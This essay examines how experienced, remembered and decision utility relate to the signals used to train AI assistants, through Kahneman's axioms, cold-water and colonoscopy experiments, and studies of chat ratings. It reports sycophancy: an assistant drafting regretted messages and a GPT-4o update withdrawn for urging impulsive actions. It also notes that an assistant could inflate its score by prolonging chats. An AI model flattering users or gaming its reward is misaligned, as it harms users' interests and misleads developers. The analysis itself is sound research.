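# Experienced, remembered and decision utility as training targets for AI assistants

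## The four meanings of utility and the signals chatbots are trained on

Utility is the economists' word for how good an outcome is for a person, and it has more than one meaning. Economists usually infer it from what a person chooses. Psychologists may instead ask how the person feels, at the time or afterwards, and the two methods can give different answers. The difference began to matter in practice when companies started training AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) on human approval. A user can like an answer, come back the next day, speak well of the assistant in a survey a month later, or end up better off, and training for one of these may not produce the others.

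A user quarrels with a friend and that evening asks an assistant to write him an angry message. The draft is sharper than anything she would have written herself, and she gives it a thumbs up and sends it. By the next morning she regrets it. Then her friend replies, hurt and angry, and she asks the assistant for the next message.

The case is invented, but similar ones have happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to sort 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. In about 50 of them, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, former partners or relatives, and many then told Claude they regretted it. A typical phrase was "It wasn't me." The wider category, in which users act on the assistant's words against their own values, made up 0.018% of conversations,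 or roughly one in 5,500. The true rate is probably higher, because the method detects regret only when the user expresses it in the same conversation.

### Four utilities in one quarrel

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, supplied the terms for taking such an evening apart.

*Instant utility* is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at that moment. If someone had asked the user to rate her mood, she might have given a high number while reading the draft and a low one at breakfast, and both ratings would have been accurate when she gave them. Adding up instant utility over an episode gives *total utility*, though a formal theory is needed to establish when adding it up is valid.

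*Predicted utility* is how good a person expects an experience to be. Just before she presses send, the user expects to feel better once her friend has read what she thinks of him, but this prediction is wrong.

*Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, and an observer can infer it from the choice without asking the user anything. She sent the draft when she could have deleted it, so sending weighed more with her than silence. She went back to the assistant for the second message when she could have written it herself or left the friend alone. These choices don't show what she felt while doing any of this.

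*Remembered utility* is a person's own overall judgement of an experience after it has ended. A week later somebody asks the user how it went with the assistant's help, and she answers "badly". Her regret is both an unpleasant feeling on the morning itself (instant utility) and a verdict on the evening before (remembered utility). The episode ended well if it was only the chat, which left her with a draft she liked, but badly if it also includes the morning after. Kahneman and colleagues allow for long, interrupted episodes of this kind, and one of their examples joins a safari in Kenya to the later slide shows and storytelling.

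They also group instant and remembered utility together as *experienced utility*, because both concern how life feels to the person living it. It is clearer to use "experienced utility" only for how an experience feels while it lasts, and "remembered utility" for how it is remembered.

### From pleasure to choice and back

Utility began as an ordinary word for usefulness. The encyclopedia entry *Utility* traces it to writers such as Ferdinando Galiani, who in 1750 defined it as a thing's capacity to bring us happiness. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham likewise defined it as an object's tendency to produce benefit, which for him consisted of pleasure and the absence of pain. In 1789 he called pleasure and pain the "sovereign masters" of mankind and argued that they determine what people ought to do and also explain what people in fact do.

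Economists used utility in this sense through the nineteenth century, then gradually moved away from it because purchases are easier to observe than pleasure. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on observed choices alone, and the meaning of "utility" changed accordingly. To say that tea gives a person more utility than coffee came to mean, more or less, that the person chooses tea when both are available.

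According to Kahneman and colleagues, two arguments kept feelings out of economics after that. One was that nobody can observe or measure a private feeling. The other was that measuring feelings is unnecessary, because a rational person who cares about pleasure will choose whatever brings the most of it, so their choices already show what pleases them most.

They replied to the complaint about measurement by arguing that loudness and warmth are also private, yet psychologists have measured them for decades. People's reports of these sensations rise with the physical stimulus in an orderly way, and the pattern is similar across people. Reports of pleasure and pain behave in much the same way.

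They answered the claim that choices suffice to measure utility with an example that the economist Paul Romer had suggested to them. A man with profound amnesia has two toasters in his kitchen. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and his gasp and the jerk of his hand show that it hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster with equal readiness. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. An economist who saw only which toaster he used would conclude that they were equally good.

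Like this man, the user in the quarrel goes back to something that ended in pain, but unlike him, she remembers the pain. A log of her visits is consistent with two explanations. She may blame herself for sending the message and have no complaint about the drafting, in which case it is sensible for her to return. Or she may feel a pull towards the next message that no longer has much to do with enjoying it, which psychologists call wanting without liking.

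Kahneman and colleagues returned to Bentham's concept of utility, but confined their analysis to cases where a "separate value judgment" has already picked out experienced utility as something that matters. They declined to endorse his view that pleasure and pain govern everything. The user might think some quarrels are worth a miserable week, and a perfect record of how the week felt would not prove her wrong.

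### How developers train an assistant on approval

An assistant starts out as a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. Such a model can produce an angry message, but prediction alone gives it little guidance on which of several angry messages a person would want, or on whether to suggest waiting until morning. Developers train for that later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT does this. The company first trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

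The classic source of the score is human comparison. A paid rater sees a request, say the one about the friend, with two replies beneath it. One is a blistering message, ready to send. The other is milder and comes with a suggestion to sleep on it. The rater picks one. When the developer has collected many thousands of these picks, it trains a second model, the *reward model* (some developers say "preference model"), to predict them. The reward model reads a request and a reply and puts out a single number, *r*. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

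P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two drafts with equal numbers each have a predicted 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises a draft's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers so that the predicted chances match the raters' picks as closely as possible. If most raters pick the blistering draft, blistering drafts will get higher numbers.

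The assistant then writes replies to new requests, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to raise its scores. This saves a great deal of human labour, because raters don't have to score each new reply. It also means that the assistant learns from predicted approval, and that the raters whose approval the model predicts had no part in the quarrel.

Developers can also use users' votes as a training signal. A thumbs rating applies to a single answer, so a developer can train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs up rather than which of two answers a person would prefer. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs data to an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout because the model had become too eager to please, to the point of "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI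 suspects that the thumbs data was one of several causes.

Approval is only part of current training. Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes starting from the company's Model Spec, a document of principles and instructions, and using signals such as thumbs ratings to teach models how to apply it. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes examples that a model has generated from such documents, though in their account human feedback still plays a central role. For some tasks, developers can use a program instead of anyone's opinion, either to check whether the assistant's code passes its tests or to compare its answer to a sum with the known answer.

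None of this helps much with the angry message. A letter to a friend has no answer key. Written principles do apply to it, but a person or model still has to judge whether the draft follows them, usually before anyone has sent it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point about Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on explicit principles. According to the paper, it reduces the dependence on people's preferences, but such methods still mostly assess isolated outputs.

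### Who gives each signal, and when

Developers and researchers have five main kinds of evidence about whether an assistant has served its user.

| Signal | Who gives it | When | In the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A paid rater, normally a stranger to the user | While reading two replies side by side | The rater picks a draft and never hears what came of it |
| Thumbs rating | The user, if she cares to vote | Usually soon after reading the answer | She votes before she sends the message |
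| Return visit | The user, by opening the assistant again | Hours, days or months later | She comes back for the second message |
| Later survey | The user, in reply to someone's questions | Days, weeks or months later | She says how the whole affair went |
| Objective outcome | A test, a clock or a record, with no question about her feelings | Whenever the result is in, from minutes to years | A record shows whether the two friends still meet |

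Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, describe current training as heavily reliant on early signals of immediate satisfaction, such as ratings and pairwise comparisons. Researchers can study longer-term effects with methods such as repeated diary entries and panels that follow the same people over time, but these are hard to run at the scale of a chatbot. Their findings are also hard to trace to any particular behaviour of the model, since many other things affect the user's life, and they tend to arrive after the developers have finished the model.

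Companies can use a signal without training on it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that the product is useful. Before a release, OpenAI also tries a candidate model on a small share of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A developer that releases whichever version brings more people back is selecting for return visits, even if no reward model uses them.

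In the model in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024), a user chooses an action *a*, and her payoff *u*(ω, *a*) depends on both that action and the state of the world ω, which the assistant may know more about than she does. The usual scores for a chatbot, such as correctness and perceived helpfulness, depend on the state of the world and the transcript of the conversation, but not on the payoff she ends up with. An assistant that maximises these scores is maximising how helpful it seems during the conversation, which can differ from how helpful it turns out to be. The angry draft can score well for being faithful to the request and well written, whatever the friend does when he reads it.

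The signals do not correspond one to one with the utilities. The thumbs rating might seem to measure instant utility, the return visit decision utility and the survey remembered utility, but even a thumbs up is ambiguous. The user may be reporting her satisfaction at that moment, her forecast of how the message will be received, or her opinion of the draft as a piece of writing. Voting is also a small choice, since she could have skipped it. The paid rater is not involved in the quarrel, does not feel the emotions it stirs up, and can at best guess what someone in the user's position would want. The record of whether the two friends still meet might match any of the four utilities or none of them, because nobody has asked the user whether she wanted to keep the friend.

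## Theory of adding up moments of experience

A user can report how she feels now or how she remembers an evening, but someone has to calculate total utility from her reports. A developer could add up her scores, average them, or take only the best moment. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would trace a person's pleasure as a curve over time, so that the area under the curve gave the quantity of happiness between two dates. Kahneman and colleagues worked out which assumptions someone must accept for that area to be the right measure of total utility.

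### From axioms to an integral

An *episode* is an unbroken stretch of time. A *temporally extended outcome* is one episode or several separate ones, such as an evening chat and the following morning. Its *utility profile* is a function f that gives the instant utility f(t) at each time t. Zero stands for a neutral feeling. For profiles f and g, f&g is f followed immediately by g.

When an outcome has gaps, Kahneman and colleagues join the pieces and drop the gaps. They also start every profile at time zero, using what they call stopwatch time instead of calendar time. An hour at a given level therefore counts the same today as in ten years. This large assumption is part of the definition of a profile, which comes before any of the axioms.

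Write f ≽ g when f has at least as much total utility as g, and f ~ g when the two have equal amounts. Axiom 1 concerns neutral time. If n is a stretch in which the person feels neither good nor bad, joining it to a profile changes nothing:

f&n ~ f

This rules out averaging. Three minutes rated 8 have an average of 8, and adding a neutral fourth minute, rated 0, would lower the average to 6 even though nothing bad has happened to the user.

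Under Axiom 2, feeling better at some moment never makes the whole worse. For profiles of equal length:

if f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then f ≽ g

If an evening's value is the sum of its moments' scores, an undeserved pleasure counts as much as an equally pleasant deserved one. If a bad hour makes the next one more pleasant, that benefit counts only through the next hour's own scores.

Axiom 3 covers the replacement of one part of an outcome by a better part. For any profile h:

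if f ≽ g, then f&h ≽ g&h and h&f ≽ h&g

If one part of an experience becomes strictly better and the rest stays the same, the whole must also become strictly better. Economists call this kind of property separability. It rules out judging a stretch of time by what comes before or after it, so anyone who thinks a good hour is worth more at the end of a life than in the middle, even if it feels the same, has to reject it.

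Suppose that somebody can rank all profiles, and that tiny changes in instant utility never make the ranking jump. Kahneman and colleagues proved that the three axioms then hold if and only if the ranking follows the size of

∫ v(f(t)) dt

where v is a continuous function that never falls as instant utility rises, and v(0) = 0. The proof cuts time into n equal slices and considers profiles that stay level within each slice. Separability, with the help of a 1968 result by the economist W. M. Gorman, makes the value of such a profile a sum, V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), with one term per slice. By Axiom 1, a slice at level x among neutral slices is worth the same wherever it stands, so all the V functions must be identical. Axiom 2 stops them from falling. As the slices get thinner, the sum becomes an integral.

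The function v is needed because the theorem requires the ratings only to rank moments and mark the neutral point. An 8 must be better than a 4 but need not be twice as good. A further judgement is needed to determine how intensity trades off against time. If someone holds that one minute at 8 is worth three minutes at 4, then v(8) = 3v(4). *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) compares this with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard method for decision utility, which infers how much better one outcome is than another from the gambles a person prefers. Duration plays the role that probability plays in the gambling method. It also gives a stronger scale, because an episode of no length has a value of exactly zero, whereas the zero point in the gambling method is arbitrary. The paper grants that some of the technical assumptions, including the complete ranking, are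 psychologically questionable.

Axiom 4 removes the need for v. Let f′ and g′ be f and g with the same constant c added over equally long periods. Then:

if f ≽ g, then f′ ≽ g′

This requires the step from 7 to 8 to count the same as the step from 3 to 4. Together with Axioms 1 and 2, it implies that total utility is given by the plain integral, ∫ f(t) dt, which for minute-by-minute scores is their sum.

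### Chats C and D

Suppose a user scores each minute of a chat on a scale where 0 is neutral and higher scores are good. Chat C lasts three minutes, all scored 8. Chat D is the same chat with two mildly good minutes added at the end, perhaps while the assistant tidies the layout of its answer. The table also includes two variations. Its last column gives the average score of the best and final minutes, which the peak-end rule uses to predict how the user will remember the chat.

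| Chat | Scores by minute | Total | Average per minute | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 8, 8, 8, 4, 4 | 32 | 6.4 | 6 |
| D with the mild minutes first | 4, 4, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 6.4 | 8 |
| C and then a neutral minute | 8, 8, 8, 0 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

D contains everything good in C plus two minutes at 4, yet the peak-end rule predicts that the user will remember it as worse. The axioms rank D higher, however much an 8 is worth. By Axiom 1, C has the same total as 8, 8, 8, 0, 0. D is at least as good as that sequence in every minute, so by Axiom 2 its total cannot be lower. If two minutes at 4 are better than two neutral minutes, D is strictly better by Axiom 3.

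Other comparisons do depend on v. Five minutes at 5 add up to 25, slightly more than C's total. But someone who cares more about intensity might square each score, which puts C ahead, 192 to 125.

Moving D's mild minutes to the start leaves the total at 32, since the integral depends only on how long the user spends at each level, but it raises the peak-end average from 6 to 8. For ranking profiles like these, the peak-end average satisfies Axiom 2, because raising one moment cannot lower the peak or the end. It violates Axiom 1, as the neutral minute in the last row shows. It also violates Axiom 3. For example, a steady chat that scores 6, 6 has a peak-end average of 6, and an uneven chat that scores 8, 2 has one of 5. Adding a minute at 4 to the end of each lowers the steady chat's peak-end average to 5 and raises the uneven chat's to 6.

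A user who says that C was better may still be right, if she means better minute for minute. In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) agree that people often have good reason to leave duration out. Someone asked "how painful was it?" can properly answer by describing the worst moment. Ariely and Loewenstein also argue that forgetting duration damages later choices only when people don't know how long the next experience will last, can't control its length, and would have found past durations a good guide. They think this combination is rare, and it hardly fits a chat, which the user can close at any time. Kahneman was more concerned. He thought that people attach their feelings to a memory that doesn't include duration, and that this memory determines their preferences unless something draws their attention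 to time.

To estimate the total from the user's memory alone, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking how long the episode lasted and, separately, how good it was on average. A user who answered both questions accurately about D would say five minutes and 6.4, which multiply to 32.

The totals depend on where zero is. If the user was marking out of ten and thought of 5 as neutral, D's last two minutes were each a point below neutral, and the totals become 9 for C and 7 for D. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the neutral feeling stays constant even when its causes change. For example, if a person puts one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that the neutral point is stable enough over a lifetime, since a person who can now afford caviar may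 no longer get the same pleasure from tuna. The problem is small over five minutes of chat but grows with the period, and Kahneman and colleagues concede that nobody can expect one scale to cover a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

### Order, timing and the facts behind a feeling

Mitrouchev mainly criticizes separability. In one example, John plays football and then has a beer. He scores the football 6, because he has the beer to look forward to, and the beer 7, because it feels like a reward, for a total of 13. On another day he has the beer first. He scores it 5, and the football −3, because he is playing on a full stomach, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev asks how the order can be irrelevant when the totals differ so much.

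The defenders reply that John has rearranged events, while the axiom is about feelings. Kahneman and colleagues had already noted that the choice between a strenuous walk and a book in the afternoon depends on whether the morning was spent playing tennis or at a computer, and they expected the afternoon's scores to reflect this. Skyrms and Narens similarly point out that serving the courses of a dinner in the wrong order changes how much pleasure each course gives. The reply succeeds in John's case because his two afternoons differ in their scores, not just in the order of those scores, and adding them up gives the ranking that Mitrouchev himself finds natural.

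Mitrouchev also proposes that the episodes be far enough apart in time not to affect each other, as when the game and the beer fall in different weeks. The axiom doesn't require this condition, but it matters when combining scores from separate conversations. A developer who measures how much users enjoy a joke in one conversation and a correction in another cannot add the two scores to predict how much they would enjoy a conversation with both, because the joke and the correction may affect each other.

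Mitrouchev reports a cleaner test that Kahneman offered later. A man wins $500, then $10,000, and then dies suddenly. The order of the prizes affects how much he enjoys them, because the smaller one pleases him more if it comes first. But once the size of each pleasure is given, Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first. Someone who thinks it is better in itself for things to improve will disagree, and scoring the pleasures more accurately will not resolve that disagreement.

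Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, raises another objection that better scoring cannot answer. He argues that the ranking of two profiles may depend on facts that are not feelings, and asks who would want a mental life in which feelings and memories were paired at random. Imagine two users who both score a chat 8, 8, 8. One is pleased because the assistant found a real error in her contract, the other because it praised a contract that will ruin her. Judged by the scores alone, the chats are equal. For Adler, asking which of two profiles is better without giving such facts is like asking whether he prefers long or short sleeves without mentioning the weather. He also sees no reason why different observers should rank profiles the same way. If they don't, two careful people could get different totals from the same record.

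His alternative is to ask people for their preferences over whole packages of experience and circumstance, which brings back a form of decision utility. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that their theorem requires a separate value judgment to come first. This condition protects the theorem but leaves open how many cases it covers. Adding up experience over time also doesn't require believing that pleasure is the thing to add. Fryxell (2019), in *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism*, starts from preferences over experiences and derives an integral of the intensity of preference.

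The other disputed assumption is time neutrality, which gives early and late moments equal weight. Kahneman and colleagues defend it by arguing that a total, unlike a decision, isn't made from a particular point in time. Discounting the future would also favour acts with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits. Mitrouchev objects that people may have personal reasons to give some hours more weight. A man might score getting up for work at −2 and playing with his cat in the evening at 7, and care more about the evening. But if he cares more about it because he enjoys it more, the score of 7 already includes that enjoyment.

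In an example Mitrouchev also discusses, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday, even if they would feel just as bad as pains on other days. He therefore chooses an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain. Mitrouchev wonders whether people always need a reason. At least for an advice-giver, neutrality about timing seems the safer starting point, since it gives a minute of regret tomorrow the same weight as an equally strong minute of satisfaction tonight.

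### Value that arrives after the chat

Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, proposes two conditions under which the separate value judgment is justified. One is *comprehensiveness*, which means that the measure captures everything relevant that the person feels at a given moment. Patients who rate their pain during a medical procedure may also feel fear or hope, and a guest who rates her happiness at a party may leave out her worry about a test result. Similarly, the user in the quarrel might score the assistant's draft at 8 while the quarrel is making her miserable.

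An episode has *personal independence* if adding it to a life would not change any other episode in that life. Read could not think of a real example. A longer episode includes more of its own effects, but some will always fall outside it unless it covers the whole life.

Independence is particularly unlikely to hold for a chat with an assistant, because people usually ask a question to do something with the answer. Suppose the blistering draft gives the user three minutes at 8, and a suggestion to wait until morning gives her three minutes at 2. The totals are 24 and 6. Eighteen minutes of later regret at −1 would wipe out the difference, and two hours at −3 would subtract 360 points. If only the minutes of the chat were counted, the regret would be left out and the draft would still score four times as high.

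Such a sum also rewards longer chats. Twenty-five minutes scored at 1 each total 25, which is more than chat C's 24, so an assistant could raise its score by keeping a user slightly amused. The sum wrongly treats the time after a short chat as neutral. If the user closes chat C and spends the next two minutes on something she scores at 6 a minute, the five minutes total 36, compared with 32 for chat D.

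The better comparison is between her life after reply A and her life after reply B:

∫ [v(f_A(t)) − v(f_B(t))] dt

with the integral running from the moment of the reply. Separability is a help here, because any stretch that would feel the same either way cancels out. The accounting can stop when the choice of reply no longer makes a difference to how she feels, which may take minutes for a joke and decades for advice about a career.

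Baucells and Bellezza (2016), in *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall*, show part of what a longer account has to contain. They write total utility as three integrals, covering the time before an event, the event itself and the time afterwards:

U = ∫ₐₙₜᵢ꜀ᵢₚₐₜᵢₒₙ u(t) dt + ∫ₑᵥₑₙₜ u(t) dt + ∫ᵣₑ꜀ₐₗₗ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility, or how good or bad a person feels at time t. Anticipation can contribute the most to the total. In two studies, travellers were happier before a holiday than during it. But in this model, anticipation can also make an event less enjoyable, because looking forward to it raises the standard a person judges it by. If an assistant assures a user that her friend will apologise, she may feel better that night but worse the next morning, when she compares what happens with what she expected.

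Even someone who cares only about total utility has a reason to care about memory, because recalling an experience can itself feel good or bad. Minardi and Savochkin (2019), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, model experiences whose memory affects well-being at later dates. Chat D ended 8 points ahead of C. Suppose that each minute the user later spends thinking about a chat feels a quarter as good as her memory of it, which adds 2 points a minute for C and 1.5 for D. After she has spent sixteen minutes thinking about each chat, their totals are equal.

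For an assistant, the total should also include the user's experience while she acts on the answer. If the answer helped her fix a program, the total includes the afternoon she saved and perhaps time she lost later because she never learned to fix such problems herself.

It may need to include other people too. The user's profile reflects her friend's hurt only so far as it hurts her. The theorem doesn't justify adding his total to hers, because it leaves the size of each person's unit arbitrary. In an example from Skyrms and Narens, Peter scores two options 5 and 4, and Paul scores them 2 and 3, so the sums tie at 7. If Peter's scores are multiplied by 100, which the theory allows, his favourite wins by 502 to 403. Multiplying the two people's scores together avoids this problem, since the second option then wins on either scale, by 12 to 10 or by 1,200 to 1,000. But Skyrms and Narens found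 no sensible way to combine the totals when one person gains and another suffers, as may happen with the user and her friend on the night she sends the message.

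## Laboratory experiments on how people remember an experience

Under the axioms for total utility, adding mild discomfort to the end of a painful experience makes it worse, but the peak-end rule predicts that people will remember it as better. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) used a tub of cold water to create a case where the two conflict.

### Cold water and film clips

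The experiment involved 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, a student held one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water by about one degree. The order of the trials varied from student to student. Each student turned a knob to report his discomfort from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 14. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter asked each one which of the first two he would rather repeat.

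Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one plus some more. Average discomfort after 60 seconds was almost the same in both trials (8.4 and 8.3), and it fell by 2.7 points during the extra half-minute. Students seem to have chosen the long trial because of this relief. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. Reporting discomfort with a knob during the trials did not cause the preference, since 24 of 37 people also chose the long trial in a repeat without the knob.

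On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this knowledge correlated only weakly with their choice (0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their memory of overall discomfort correlated strongly with the choice (0.80), so decision utility followed remembered utility rather than total utility. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. No student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

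However, the experiment doesn't show that the peak and the end have a special role. Average discomfort was also lower in the long trial, so a student who remembered the average would have made the same choice.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, also studied pleasant experiences. They showed 32 students six pleasant film clips, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, and six unpleasant ones, such as one of an amputation. The clips had no plot, so the researchers could cut them to about a third of their length without changing their subject. Each student saw the short version of some clips and the long version of others, moved a slider during each clip to show how they felt from moment to moment, and then rated each clip as a whole on a 100-point line.

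Tripling the length of the pleasant clips raised their average rating only from 50 to 53, which could easily be chance. For the unpleasant clips, the average rose from 55 to 65, with higher numbers meaning more displeasure, but the students also felt worse as those clips went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the peak and the end, length had no further effect. Peak and end together correlated with the overall ratings at 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. For the unpleasant clips, the peak alone had a slightly higher correlation (0.76).

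One clip, which showed waves breaking on a beach, closely resembled the comparison between chats C and D. Viewers' average feeling stayed positive throughout, yet they rated the long version 45 and the short one 51. The extra minute of waves made the whole seem less pleasant, even though the minute itself was mildly pleasant.

In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the clips from memory at the end of the session, and only half knew beforehand that they would have to. Among those who hadn't known, length mattered even less for the unpleasant clips, though the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. In their ranking of the pleasant clips, a puppy playing with a flower moved up and the waves moved down. Fredrickson and Kahneman speculate that these students were partly judging the idea of each clip, and the idea of a puppy is appealing even if watching one for a hundred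 seconds becomes tiresome. Users who rate an assistant from memory may likewise be rating their idea of it.

### Colonoscopies

Redelmeier and Kahneman asked patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to report their pain every minute. In the 101 cases that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, the procedure lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes predicted how patients judged the whole procedure, both that day and a month later, but the procedure's length did not. The full study, published in 1996, covered 154 colonoscopies and 133 patients having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients' memories of total pain again correlated with peak pain and pain in the last three minutes.

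The doctors and nurses present also judged how much each patient had suffered, without seeing the patient's reports, and they neglected duration too. Varey and Kahneman had found the same when participants read discomfort scores that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. The participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. A paid rater who reads a transcript is likewise judging an experience she didn't have, and she might mark a conversation down for a harmless extra turn.

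These recordings could not show that a gentler ending causes a better memory, because patients with gentler endings may have differed in other ways. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 patients at a Toronto hospital. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but much less painful than moving it. Staff opened a sealed envelope with the instruction only in the final stage of the examination, so the instruction could not affect how they carried out the earlier part.

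| Measure | Usual procedure | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients given the gentler ending remembered the procedure as half a point less painful. The trial doesn't quite show that patients will remember more pain as less, though it is sometimes cited as proof, because these patients had slightly less pain in total. Average pain multiplied by length was about 97 for them and 99 for the others. The gentler ending added less than a minute on average, and their earlier pain happened to be slightly lower.

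The evidence on return visits is weaker. Redelmeier and colleagues followed the patients through billing records for a median of 5.3 years, and chance could easily explain the gap between the return rates of 48% and 53%. The group with the gentler ending happened to include fewer people who had had a colonoscopy before and more with normal results, and both differences made that group less likely to return regardless of the ending. After adjusting for these differences and for the reason for the examination, the researchers estimated that the gentler ending raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a margin of error from 2% to 96%. They chose which factors to adjust for through a statistical search of the same data, so this estimate is less reliable than the difference in memory.

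Patients who remembered the procedure as worse were less likely to return. Of those who ranked it the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad. The pain patients reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they returned. If this holds for assistants, a return visit is better evidence of how a user remembers earlier chats than of how she felt during them. But medical history and test results predicted return most strongly, and a user may likewise come back mainly because she has another task.

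### Peak and end against the plain average

In the trial, patients' average pain correlated more strongly with their remembered discomfort (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or pain at the end (0.33) did, which fits the peak-end rule less well. Redelmeier and colleagues did not report how well peak and end pain together predicted remembered discomfort. In the film study, the average feeling during a clip did not improve on the prediction from the peak and end, which suggests that the measures carried much the same information.

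*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 results from this literature. Peak and end together correlated with people's later evaluations at 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The average over the whole experience predicted those evaluations about as well. Peak and end were better predictors than the beginning, the least intense moment, or whether the experience improved or worsened. Duration had almost no effect.

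A correlation of 0.58 means that peak and end account for about a third of the variation in people's evaluations. This is a strong result for psychology, but the remaining two-thirds comes from other factors, including differences in how people use a rating scale.

The average can predict how people remember an experience as well as peak and end can, because the measures usually move together. A steady experience has the same peak, end and average. In a varied one, a very painful peak or a bad ending also raises the average pain. The measures differ when an intense moment is too short to affect the average much, or when reordering the same moments changes the end but not the average, as when chat D's mild minutes move to the start. Alaybek and colleagues found that the peak-end effect was robust across the conditions they compared, but the wording of the question can change its size. When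 people rate their well-being over a period, the weight of peaks and ends depends on whether the question is global or specific, and on whether a peak means a moment, a day or a week.

The evidence is therefore stronger for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule. The plain average and the peak-end average both leave out duration and predict that people will remember chat C as better than chat D.

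### Ratings of single turns and whole conversations

Conversations offer another test, because people can rate each reply and then the whole conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, paid workers to chat with versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot from before ChatGPT, and with a related model. Each side wrote six messages. Workers marked each reply as it arrived for qualities such as being interesting or human-like, and at the end gave the chatbot scores from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that later replies generally contributed more to the final scores.

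Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, found something similar in conversations about films. They had five outside workers read each of 40 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another. The workers rated three of the recommender's replies and then the whole dialogue. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall rating more than the earlier turns did. One worker explained a good score by writing that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end".

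Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found the opposite. In their study, 51 users brought their own questions to 25 people who acted as search assistants and looked up the answers online. After each of the 1,131 dialogues, the user went back through it and rated each turn, then the whole dialogue. The researchers used the turn ratings to predict which of two dialogues the same user had rated higher. Their predictions improved when they gave the early turns more weight.

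A plain average of the users' own turn ratings picked the right dialogue 86.6% of the time, and weighting the turns by position raised this only slightly, to 87.8%. As in the meta-analysis, the plain average was already a good predictor.

The most likely explanation for the three studies' different results is that people give weight to the turn that matters most, which comes at different points in different conversations. The chats with BlenderBot began with greetings, which are weak evidence of a chatbot's quality. A conversation about finding a film succeeds once the person accepts a suggestion, often at the end. People who come with a question probably ask it first, so the first answer covers most of what they wanted to know and later turns deal with details. The search dialogues also had only about three replies each, so "early" often meant the first of three.

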